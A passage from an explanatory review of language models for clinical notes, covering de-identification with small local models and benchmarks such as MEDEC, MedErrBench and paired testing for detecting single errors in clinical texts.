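Worked examples might have helped too, mainly by reducing false alarms. Burkin tested this on English nursing notes, using pattern rules together with Gemma 4, a newer Google model with 26 billion parameters. The combination found 95.9% of identifying details with or without 40 invented examples, but the examples raised precision from 77% to 84%. With Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, examples raised precision from 13% to 38% but lowered sensitivity from 97% to 93%.

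The newest of Lausanne's four general models dates from January 2025, and Burkin's results suggest that small models have improved since. In Burkin's final test, Gemma 4 with pattern rules found 96.5% of 889 identifying details, with 83% precision. Adding a clinical encoder raised the share found to 98.9% but lowered precision. These scores are more generous than Lausanne's because they count any overlap with a detail as a success, even if the model gets its type wrong. The text was also in English. An older rule-based program with word lists made for these notes did about as well, missing 24 details compared with 10 for the system with the encoder.

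Among the newer models, larger ones still found more details. In an earlier comparison on similar notes, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 found 97% of details, a 12-billion-parameter version 93% and the smallest version 89%. When Burkin let Gemma 4 check its own findings, it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true details.

Hospitals may be able to run the larger of these models on modest hardware by compressing them. Lausanne's graphics cards did not support the usual two-byte format, so the team stored each parameter in four bytes. Mistral Small then needed about 96 GB, more than the 72 GB on the team's three cards, so part of it ran from slower main memory. Burkin ran a compressed four-bit version of Gemma 4 on a workstation with one 16 GB card, at about 0.4 seconds per note. The English health trust in *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* also used a four-bit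 version of a 27-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB processor.

OpenAI's newer gpt-oss-20B scored far above Llama 3.1 8B on the multilingual medical benchmark in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026). But when Palacios and colleagues asked it to copy out whole notes with the identifying details replaced, it cut its output short, as Meditron3-Phi4 had done with translations. It found fewer of those details than an older system, which found 76%. Asking for a list of the details instead, as Burkin did, keeps the answer short and makes this failure less likely.

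## Finding one wrong sentence in a clinical note

The tests in Lausanne assumed the hospital's letters were correct, but clinical notes contain mistakes. In an American survey cited in *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), one in five patients who had read a note about themselves reported a mistake, and 40% of them considered it serious. A model running on a hospital's own computers could in principle check every note before a doctor signs it.

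MEDEC, the main public test of this ability, is a two-part collection of 3,848 clinical texts. Each text is either correct or contains exactly one error.

| | Exam-style texts | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Questions from medical board exams | Records from three University of Washington hospital systems |
| Number of texts | 3,360 | 488 |
| Who inserted the errors | Four annotators with medical backgrounds | Four medical students |
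| How | Wrote a wrong exam answer into the text | Replaced a medical term with a similar one |
| Training texts | 2,189 | None |
| Test texts | 597, of which 311 have an error | 328, of which 164 have an error |

The hospital notes are real, but they summarize a patient's condition and give the reasons for treatment, so they probably explain more than a typical progress note. The students also had to choose errors that contradicted at least two other parts of the note.

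MEDEC has five types of error: a wrong diagnosis, next step (called management), treatment, drug or infectious organism. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for the exam-style test texts, and subtracting these from the totals gives the counts for the hospital notes. Management errors make up 43% of the errors in the hospital notes and 31% in the exam texts, while treatment errors make up 4% and 16%, respectively.

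### One example, three tasks

In one test text, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The examination finds a double heartbeat at the tip of the heart, a prominent wave in the neck veins and an extra heart sound, but no murmur. The text gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The right answer is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. A model has three tasks:

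1. Flag the text as containing an error.
2. Identify the sentence with the error, here the one with the diagnosis.
3. Write a corrected sentence.

Four OpenAI models flagged the text, found the wrong sentence and corrected it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the text but picked another sentence. It kept the wrong diagnosis of aortic stenosis and replaced "There are no audible murmurs" with a description of the murmur that this disease usually causes, which made the note more consistent with the wrong diagnosis. The diagnosis and the findings conflict, and a reader has to judge which is wrong from the text, whereas somebody on a ward could listen to the patient's heart again.

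Corrections are hard to score automatically. In another text, the right diagnosis is Bruton agammaglobulinemia, an inherited lack of antibodies, and several models wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease. That answer scores about 94% on word overlap, but leaving the wrong diagnosis in place would still score about 86%. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that gives extra weight to key medical terms, but a correct synonym would still lose marks if it isn't on the list of terms.

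### The doctors' scores and the first models

Two doctors read 569 of the 925 test texts between them. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of models from 2024. For the second task, a model gets an error-free text right if it doesn't flag it.

| | Flagging the text | Finding the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6 | 65.9 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6 | 66.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 65.6 |
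| o1-preview | 67.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.9 | 47.6 |
| Phi-3, 7 billion parameters | 52.8 | 24.4 |
| Program that never flags anything | 48.7 | 48.7 |

Phi-3 was the only one of these models that a hospital could download. It was barely better than guessing at the first task, and at the second it was much worse than the program that never flags anything.

Two models can have similar accuracy even if one mostly raises false alarms and the other mostly misses errors. Based on the published results for each error type, o1-preview found 95% of the errors but also flagged about 62% of the correct texts, while Claude found 63% of the errors and flagged about 22% of the correct ones. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) therefore scores models on matched notes with and without the error.

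The doctors' scores are an unreliable standard for comparison. On the 242 texts that both doctors read, they agreed on whether there was an error only 69% of the time, which is a kappa of roughly 0.4 if each flagged about half of the texts. Some labels are also debatable, because the correct answer in an exam is the best next step, and a wrong answer is not always a medical error. For example, one text describes a tired woman with heartburn, mild anaemia and a fast pulse, and its supposed error is "Fecal occult blood test is completed". The reference correction refers her for an endoscopy instead, but testing for hidden blood is reasonable, and Doctor 2 marked the text as correct.

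### Exam texts and hospital notes

Models might do worse on hospital notes because the notes contain local abbreviations. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for two hosted models. For each test text, the software found the ten most similar texts in the training set and added them to the prompt with their answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

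| Model | Exam texts: flag | Hospital notes: flag | Exam texts: sentence | Hospital notes: sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 68.6 |
| o1-mini | 72.9 | 75.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

GPT-4.1 flagged errors more accurately in the exam texts, and o1-mini did so in the hospital notes. Both differences are about 3 points, and with test sets of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 6 points. The study also reports an overall accuracy of 72.3% for o1-mini, which is lower than its score on either set of texts, so these figures can't all come from the same run.

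Other models show larger gaps, in both directions. o1-preview fell from 73% on the exam texts to 58% on the hospital notes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68% to 75%. Ben Abacha and colleagues note that the exam questions are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. That could explain o1-preview's drop but not Claude's rise. Doctor 2 also did 8 points better on the hospital notes.

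These results don't isolate the effect of note structure, because the two parts differ in the mix of error types, how the annotators chose the errors and whether models could have seen the text before, as well as in writing style. A fair test would put the same error into the same case written in both styles, much as the ten Japanese physicians wrote up the same ten cases.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the retrieved examples help models with the hospital's shorthand. This seems doubtful, because every example came from the exam-style training texts, which are unlikely to contain abbreviations used only in Washington hospitals.

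Retrieving similar examples helped a little overall. GPT-4.1's accuracy at flagging errors was 68.1% without examples, 71.2% with ten random examples and 72.9% with ten similar ones. It found about 67% of the errors with either kind of example, but the similar ones reduced false alarms from 24% to 21% of the correct texts, or about 15 fewer texts.

Even this gain may come from overlap between the training and test sets. *MExAS* (2026), which reuses the collection, counts 1,497 exam cases that appear both with and without an error. If one version was in the training set and the other in the test set, the search could have put the right answer in the prompt. This can't have happened often, because GPT-4.1 would then have scored far above 75% on the exam texts.

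Ahmed and colleagues also tried Phi-3, BioGPT and several Llama models but left out the results because they were much worse. It is therefore unclear whether retrieval would help a model that a hospital can run itself.

### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Retrieval changes the examples for every note. Prompt optimisation instead improves the instructions once, before anyone uses the system. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, tested a method called GEPA, which works as follows:

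1. The model that will do the checking reads a small batch of training texts with the current prompt.
2. A second model, the reflector, sees the answers, the score and an explanation of each mistake, including the wrong sentence and its correction. It then rewrites the prompt.
3. The program tries the new prompt on separate validation texts, which the reflector never sees. It keeps any prompt that is the best so far on at least one of them, so that a prompt with an unusual strength survives.
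4. The reflector combines parts of the surviving prompts, and the cycle repeats. The prompt with the best validation score wins.

The checking model's parameters stay the same throughout. All the training and validation texts were exam-style, so the hospital notes test whether a prompt works on unfamiliar text. The table gives percentage accuracy at flagging with MEDEC's original prompt and with the optimised one.

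| Model | Exam: original | Exam: optimised | Hospital: original | Hospital: optimised | All: original | All: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 57.6 | 72.9 | 66.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.2 | 70.0 | 53.4 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.5 | 67.3 | 55.3 | 70.1 | 60.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 | 61.5 | 53.7 | 65.9 | 56.8 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.2 | 64.2 | 53.0 | 57.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
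| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 50.3 | 53.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.1 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 51.4 |

Three other hosted models, tested only with the original prompt, scored 67% (Grok 4), 66% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

With a better prompt, Qwen3 14B did about as well as GPT-5 did with the original prompt. It also scored within a point of Qwen3 32B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that can run only the smaller model may therefore lose little performance.

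The two smallest models did not benefit from optimisation. Afterwards, Qwen3 0.6B scored 52.1% on the exam texts, 50.0% on the hospital notes and 51.4% overall. A program that flagged every text would get exactly the same scores, so the model had probably stopped distinguishing between texts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's scores were almost identical.

For the larger models, much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. With the original prompt, Qwen3 32B flagged 76% of the correct exam texts as containing an error. The best prompt for GPT-5 tells it to be conservative and to accept reasonable variations in practice. It also contains some medical facts, such as the usual cause of infection in the heart's right-sided valves. Myles and colleagues report that optimisation also slightly lowered sensitivity.

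This may also explain why most models improved more on the hospital notes than on the exam texts used for optimisation. Myles and colleagues take the result as evidence that the prompts generalise, but a model that flags too much will improve on almost any text when told to flag less, even if it is no better at recognising errors.

The method suits hospitals that can't send notes outside the hospital. GPT-5 can write the prompt using only public exam texts, and the local model reads the patients' notes. The Qwen3 models also often worked well as their own reflectors. A clinician can read the finished prompt before anyone uses it, which is impossible with fine-tuned parameters.

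Systems that call a model several times have not clearly done better than a single call. MedGuards runs two copies of a model and uses a third to settle disagreements. With Doubao 1.5, a large hosted model, it reached 77.0% for flagging errors and 71.6% for finding the wrong sentence. BLUEmed adds passages from two medical websites and a debate between two models. It reached 69.1% on the exam texts, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5 with one optimised prompt. Its live web searches would also have to be removed, because they might send parts of a patient's note outside the hospital.

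### Small models on MedErrBench and later tests

*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test in English, Chinese and Arabic, built with the help of clinicians. It adds five types of error to those in MEDEC: misread laboratory values and mistakes in physiology, histology, anatomy and epidemiology. The types are still hard to tell apart. A review found that 7.5% of the English test texts were labelled with the wrong type, mostly because annotators had confused management with treatment.

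The English test has 208 texts, half of them with an error. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Flagging the text | Finding the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 50.5 | 43.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 54.3 | 24.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B (medical) | 57.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.3 | 49.0 |
| Doubao 1.5 (hosted) | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Program that never flags anything | 50.0 | 50.0 |

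With 208 texts, the margin of error is about 7 points, so only HuatuoGPT among the five downloadable models was marginally better than guessing. MedGemma 27B's low score for finding the sentence means that it wrongly flagged at least 53 of the 104 correct texts. None of these models had an optimised prompt, and Qwen3's results suggest that one might help.

Medical training did not give these models an advantage in finding the wrong sentence. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that medical models generally beat the general models they were built on, but it averaged results over many kinds of test, including exam questions. Recognising an error may depend more on reasoning than on extra training on medical text.

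In *MedRECT*, Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa (2025) used a language model to screen MEDEC's 597 exam-style test texts and kept 458. On these, Qwen3 32B found the wrong sentence 10 percentage points more often when it reasoned step by step before answering than when it answered directly. Fine-tuning it on about 8,000 examples in Japanese and English improved its performance further.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which is small enough for many hospitals to run, found the wrong sentence in 86% of the texts with an error, and GPT-5 found it in 96%. These figures look far better than MEDEC's because they leave out the correct texts. The F1 scores for flagging imply that both models also raised false alarms on at least 44% of the correct texts. The screening may also have made the test easier by removing hard texts along with faulty ones.

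### How inserted errors differ from natural ones

When someone inserts an error into a note, the rest of the note still supports the right answer. In the baseball player's case, one sentence contradicts the other details, which all point to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. When a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis in practice, the note may contain no contradiction, because the doctor often then looks for findings that fit the diagnosis, orders tests for it and prescribes drugs to treat it.

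A small error can also be impossible to detect from the note alone. The surgical note at the start of this reference contains "K 3.1 repl, Hb 84". If the doctor had typed a potassium of 4.1, a careful reader might wonder why someone had replaced it. But a haemoglobin of 94 would contradict nothing else in the note, so MEDEC's students could not have used that error.

Detection also depends on the type of error. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), models were best at detecting planted errors in patient identifiers, doses, units and codes, with scores of 0.83 to 0.93 on a scale where 0 means they could not tell faulty versions from sound ones. Scores were 0.45 to 0.74 for missing steps and misused evidence. Wrongly reported clinical values, like the haemoglobin, were among the hardest errors to detect.

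MEDEC's prompt also tells the model that a text contains one error or none. A real note may contain several, and nobody knows in advance how many notes have any. *MExAS* keeps errors in only about 5% of its MEDEC texts. GPT-4.1 with retrieved examples had a precision of 77% on the original test. If only 5% of texts contained an error, its precision would fall to about 14% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

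The share of faulty notes depends heavily on what counts as faulty. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 565 notes written by three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that draft a note from a recorded consultation. They used language models to propose and challenge possible errors, and confirmed at least one error in 31% of the notes. Under other standards, the share ranged from 28% to 97%. Omissions made up 23% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other audits.

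### What a note cannot reveal

MEDEC includes no omission errors, although omissions may be the most common errors in notes written by AI scribes. Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. A normal chest examination is plausible, so a model that reads only the note may have no way to detect the error.

Comparing a note with the consultation transcript can expose an invented examination, but it is much less effective at finding omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed known facts from notes and gave a model both the note and the transcript. The best of eight simple designs had an AUROC of 57.5%, little better than guessing. It flagged 8% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes. The same design had an AUROC of 81% on 300 MEDEC texts, with no source to check them against.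 All eight designs used the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off, so other models may do better.

Because an omission leaves no sentence to examine, Fox and colleagues had the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. Another flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions planted in messages to patients, roughly the same share as they caught of other errors.

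A transcript contains only what people said. If the doctor who wrote the surgical note had checked the patient's legs for swelling and said nothing, neither the note nor a transcript would contain the finding. Someone would have to ask the doctor or examine the patient again to recover it.

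## Testing models on the same note with and without an error

Several of the models tested on MEDEC found most of the planted errors, but they also flagged most of the correct texts. A paired test exposes this by giving the model two versions of the same text, one with an error and one without, and crediting it only if it flags just the version with the error. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 open models this way in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. Ten had 3 to 8 billion parameters, three had 27 to 32 billion, and two had 70 billion.

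The pairs came from the exam-style part of MEDEC (286 pairs), the English and Chinese parts of MedErrBench (104 and 100) and the Japanese part of MedRECT (190). Nearly all of these texts began as medical exam questions, and the test left out MEDEC's hospital notes. The two versions in each pair differ by one sentence. The model received each version separately, with no mention of the other.

Zhang and Beheshti tested every model with two prompts. The neutral prompt asked the model to review the note as a skilled doctor, and the conservative one told it to prefer "no error" when the text was ambiguous. With each prompt, they generated answers both by always taking the most probable token and by choosing tokens with some randomness. The model had to quote the passage containing the error, explain its reasoning, state its confidence and answer yes or no.

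### Four outcomes and one score

A pair can turn out in four ways. The last column gives approximate results for Gemma 3-4B, a general model from Google.

| Version with the error | Version without it | Outcome | Gemma 3-4B, per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Cleared | Both correct | 46 |
| Flagged | Flagged | Both flagged | 896 |
| Cleared | Cleared | Both cleared | 26 |
| Cleared | Flagged | Reversed | 32 |

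The Both-Correct Rate is the share of pairs in which the model gets both notes right, here 4.6%. It adapts a score from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), where a group of near-identical examples counts as a success only if the model gets all of them right.

Gemma 3-4B has a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 7.2%. With equal numbers of faulty and correct texts, its F1 is respectable:

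F1 = 2 × 94.2 ÷ (2 × 94.2 + 92.8 + 5.8) = 66%

A program that always answers "error" does just as well on F1. Its sensitivity is 100% and its precision is 50%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or two thirds. Its Both-Correct Rate is zero because it never labels a correct text as correct.

A strong bias limits the Both-Correct Rate in the same way for any model. Every both-correct pair includes a faulty version that the model flagged, so the rate can't exceed sensitivity. Every such pair also includes a correct version that the model cleared, so the rate can't exceed specificity either:

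Both-Correct Rate ≤ the smaller of sensitivity and specificity

Gemma 3-4B could therefore never have scored above 7.2%, however many errors it found.

### What guessing would score

A model that tosses a coin for each version gets both right with a probability of ½ × ½, or 25%, which Zhang and Beheshti use as the level for guessing. A model that flags 90% of texts regardless of content gets both right with a probability of only 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. In general, a model that flags at a fixed rate p scores p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. A model that scores below 25% may therefore be slightly better than guessing but strongly biased towards one answer.

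Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found the same problem in software. They asked 68 models to flag code with a security flaw and to clear the repaired version. Random guessing would have done better than 65 of them. Cichoń and Dmitruk propose counting the pairs where a model judges both versions correctly and subtracting those where it gets both wrong. A model that flags code at a fixed rate, whether or not the code is flawed, should get equal numbers of each and therefore score zero.

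Subtracting the share of pairs a model reversed from the share it got right can change the ranking. Qwen3 8B got both versions right in 20.7% of the software pairs, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 17.7%. But Qwen reversed 11.2% of the pairs and Claude only 1.9%, so Qwen's net score was 9.5 points and Claude's was 15.8.

The net score can also be calculated without any pairs. Sensitivity counts the both-correct and both-flagged pairs, while the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) counts the both-flagged and reversed ones. Subtracting the second from the first removes the both-flagged pairs:

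Both-Correct Rate − reversed pairs = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Since the share of reversed pairs can't be negative, the right-hand side is the lowest possible Both-Correct Rate. A model with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity could score anywhere from 20% to 60%. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) works out the range of such scores possible at a given accuracy.

Sensitivity and specificity, reported side by side, are enough to reveal the bias of a model like Gemma 3-4B, so Zhang and Beheshti go too far in calling paired testing "the only way" to separate real ability from bias when accuracy is low. Paired testing adds a measure of how much the model's answer depends on the text that both versions of the note share.

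### How the 15 models did

The table shows averages across the four test sets and four settings. F1 is calculated for equal numbers of faulty and correct texts, and the net score is sensitivity plus specificity minus 100. All figures except the net score are percentages.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Both-Correct Rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4 | 51.4 | 64 | 28.0 | 20.8 |
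| UltraMedical 70B (medical) | 47.0 | 73.5 | 54 | 25.7 | 20.5 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 61.2 | 56.0 | 60 | 23.1 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6 | 51.4 | 60 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| UltraMedical 8B (medical) | 43.4 | 65.0 | 49 | 20.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 83.5 | 27.8 | 65 | 17.0 | 11.3 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 66.5 | 38.6 | 58 | 15.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 70.9 | 34.5 | 60 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 86.1 | 18.4 | 64 | 12.7 | 4.5 |
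| Qwen 3-8B | 56.4 | 49.4 | 54 | 12.1 | 5.8 |
| MediPhi 4B (medical) | 87.4 | 15.4 | 64 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2 | 21.0 | 64 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 84.1 | 17.5 | 63 | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 | 10.9 | 64 | 7.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2 | 7.2 | 66 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Thirteen of the 15 models fell below 25%. By net score, most were slightly better than guessing, which is still a poor result. Results were worst among the ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, which a hospital could run most easily. None of them had a net score above 12 points.

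Gemma 3-4B has the highest F1 in the table but the lowest Both-Correct Rate. A program that always answers "error" has an F1 of 68.5% on MEDEC, where 52% of the texts contain an error. The three models with the highest F1 on MEDEC, Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, also had the three lowest Both-Correct Rates. The two rankings agreed more on the English part of MedErrBench, where two of the top three models by F1 were also in the top three by Both-Correct Rate.

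The same problem affects MedRECT's own results. Iwase and colleagues report that always answering "error" scores an F1 of 71.3% on their full Japanese set. Eight of the 17 model configurations they tested scored lower, including all three medical models.

Larger models usually did better, but Qwen's score fell from 17.0% at 4 billion parameters to 12.1% at 8 billion before rising to 28.0% at 32 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model was released later than the 8-billion one, which may explain the dip.

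In all 60 combinations of model and test set, the Both-Correct Rate was lower than it would have been if the model's answers to the two versions were independent. It averaged 15.4%, against an expected 21.9%. The two versions share all but one sentence, so this is hardly surprising. Nor is it necessarily bad, though Zhang and Beheshti treat it as a further sign of failure. At a given sensitivity and specificity, a lower Both-Correct Rate also means fewer reversed pairs.

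### Medical models against general ones

In four of five comparisons, the medical model had a higher Both-Correct Rate than a general model of similar size and family. The exception was MediPhi, which scored 10.7%, compared with 12.7% for Phi-4-mini.

| Medical and general model | Gain in Both-Correct Rate, points | Gain in net score, points |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3-27B | 12.9 | 11.0 |
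| MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3-4B | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| UltraMedical 70B and Llama 3.1-70B | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| UltraMedical 8B and Llama 3.1-8B | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| MediPhi 4B and Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | −1.7 |

The net score distinguishes better recognition of errors from a weaker tendency to answer "error". On this score, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma keeps most of its advantage, but the 4-billion-parameter version loses about two thirds, so it improved mainly by flagging fewer notes. The UltraMedical comparisons are also inexact because those models build on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

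Ma and colleagues found no consistent advantage for medical models on MedErrBench. On MedRECT's Japanese texts, the general model Qwen3 32B found 72.5% of the wrong sentences when it reasoned step by step, compared with 62.1% for HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model with 72 billion parameters. But these studies compared models from different families, so differences in age, design and general training could hide a benefit from medical training. Both results are compatible with Zhang and Beheshti's table, where a general model comes first even though most medical models beat general models from the same family. A hospital should therefore include strong general models in its own comparison.

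### Bias changes with the test set and the prompt

A model can lean towards "error" on one test set and towards "no error" on another. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese texts but 69% of the Japanese ones. Errors were present in 50% of the Chinese texts and 64% of the Japanese ones, which could explain only part of the difference. When models were grouped by whether they flagged under 40% of texts, 40 to 60%, or at least 60%, eight of the 15 changed group between sets.

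Zhang and Beheshti attribute these changes to language, but their design can't establish this because the sets are not translations of each other and differ in difficulty. Ma and colleagues rated 65% of their English questions as hard, compared with 23% of the Chinese ones. Flag rates also differed between the two English sets, with 14 of the 15 models flagging more texts in MedErrBench than in MEDEC, although MedErrBench has a slightly smaller share of errors. Gemma 3-27B flagged 67% of the texts in MEDEC and 92% in MedErrBench. A hospital can't assume that a model's bias on a public test will carry over to its own notes, even when both are in the same language.

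The prompt can change the bias even more. The next table compares the two prompts when the model always chose the most probable token. The first three numeric columns are percentages.

| Model and test set | Prompt | Texts flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B, MEDEC | Neutral | 75 | 84 | 35 | 19 |
| MedGemma 27B, MEDEC | Conservative | 14 | 19 | 92 | 11 |
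| Llama 3.1-70B, MedErrBench English | Neutral | 96 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B, MedErrBench English | Conservative | 57 | 76 | 62 | 38 |

The conservative prompt made MedGemma miss most of the errors it had found before and lowered its net score. The same prompt improved Llama's results, because Llama had been flagging almost everything. Llama's Both-Correct Rate on this set ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across the four settings, so a hospital that tested only one prompt could badly misjudge the model.

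### Finding the sentence without judging it

Zhang and Beheshti also checked which passage a model quoted as wrong when it had flagged both versions of a note. In one example, the faulty version names the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* and the correct one names *Haemophilus influenzae*. If a model quotes the sentence with the bacterium as an error both times, it has found the relevant sentence but hasn't distinguished the correct version from the faulty one.

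A quotation counted as a hit if it was contained in the changed sentence or shared at least 60% of its words. The table shows averages across the 15 models. Zhang and Beheshti emphasise the hits on faulty versions, but readers also need the hits on correct versions to interpret those results.

| Test set | Hits on the faulty version | Hits on the correct version | Picking a sentence at random |
|---|---|---|---|
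| MEDEC, English | 69% | 43% | 13% |
| MedErrBench, English | 87% | 82% | 9% |
| MedErrBench, Chinese | 70% | 64% | 28% |
| MedRECT, Japanese | 42% | 26% | 10% |

On MEDEC, models quoted the changed sentence much more often when it was wrong, which suggests that they reacted to the error. On MedErrBench, they quoted it almost as often when it was right. A simpler explanation for the MedErrBench results is that a model told to quote a medical mistake picks this sentence because it usually contains the exam answer, such as a diagnosis or treatment. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that prominent medical terms may account for some of the hits.

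A second check of the MEDEC result compared the meaning of each quotation with that of every sentence in the text. The changed sentence was the closest match in 65 to 67% of cases. This confirms that models quote the changed sentence but does not explain why they do.

Fine-tuning can make a model better at locating an error without clearly improving its judgement of whether there is one. After Iwase and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 32B, it found the sentence containing the error 9.0 percentage points more often in Japanese and 7.4 points more often in English. Its F1 score for flagging texts with errors did not clearly change in either language. By MEDEC's original scoring, the fine-tuned model scored 90.6% for finding the sentence, while two doctors scored 76.7% and 64.6%. It scored only 62.0% for deciding whether a text had an error, compared with the doctors' 81.3% and 68.9%, because it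 raised more false alarms.

The software study suggests that a model's internal calculations can contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the numbers that models compute while reading code. For pairs of nearly equal length, the classifier typically ranked the flawed version above the repaired one 78% of the time. In their written answers, six models did so in only 50 to 57% of all pairs. But the classifier relied mainly on code that repairs add, and it was close to guessing when a repair had removed code. Nobody has yet tried this method on the clinical pairs.

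Zhang and Beheshti suggest fine-tuning models on matched pairs of notes, or using separate steps to find a suspicious sentence and to judge it, but they tested neither. Training on pairs seems more promising, since it would penalise a model for quoting the same sentence as wrong in both notes.

### Better prompts and stronger models

Zhang and Beheshti gave the models no worked examples and did no fine-tuning, because they argued that few hospitals would do either. They conclude that changing the prompt affects which errors the models make but doesn't close the gap. They base this conclusion on two handwritten prompts, and the prompt optimisation study by Myles and colleagues provides evidence against it.

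Myles and colleagues did not report Both-Correct Rates, but their accuracy figures imply a minimum. The rate must be at least sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to (2 × accuracy) − 1 when faulty and correct texts are about equally common. The table applies this to MEDEC's exam-style texts. The approximation can be off by about 3 points, and chance adds a margin of roughly 7 or 8 points.

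| Model | Minimum Both-Correct Rate, original prompt | Minimum after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 63% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10% | 28% |

With an optimised prompt, Qwen3 32B must therefore have got both versions right in about 40% of pairs, compared with 22.6% in Zhang and Beheshti's test on the same collection. Some of the difference may come from how the two teams ran the model. Iwase and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning makes Qwen3 32B better at this task, and Zhang and Beheshti don't mention it in their published settings. But within Myles and colleagues' study, only the prompt changed. Optimising the prompt requires labelled texts, but MEDEC's public ones were enough.

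Worked examples can help too. On Chinese texts, Ma and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 65.0% to 71.5% by adding examples to a prompt that already defined the error types. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that error-free examples reduce false alarms because they show the model what a correct text looks like.

Zhang and Beheshti tested only one hosted model, GPT-5 mini, and only on MEDEC, where its Both-Correct Rate was 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. GPT-5's accuracy suggests that the strongest models do much better than this, so the paired results are evidence about open models with simple prompts, not about language models in general.

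The pairs have weaknesses. MEDEC does not link its faulty and correct texts, so Zhang and Beheshti matched them by shared words and left out 25 faulty texts that had no match. The 190 Japanese pairs share only 105 correct texts, so one false alarm can count against a model in several pairs. Some exam answers labelled as errors are also acceptable in practice, so a model that finds no error in either version of such a note may be right.

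All the errors were substitutions, in which a wrong statement replaces a correct one. The same scoring would work for omissions, with the complete note as the correct version. In the earlier test of AI-scribe notes, the better method for finding omissions had a net score of about 31 points, higher than the average for any of the 15 open models, but that method could compare each note with a transcript.

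### Could a biased model serve as a first filter?

Zhang and Beheshti suggest that a model that flags too much could still pick out suspicious notes for a clinician, who would then judge every flag. They say this would require errors to be common enough to keep precision workable, and someone to watch for alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore warnings.

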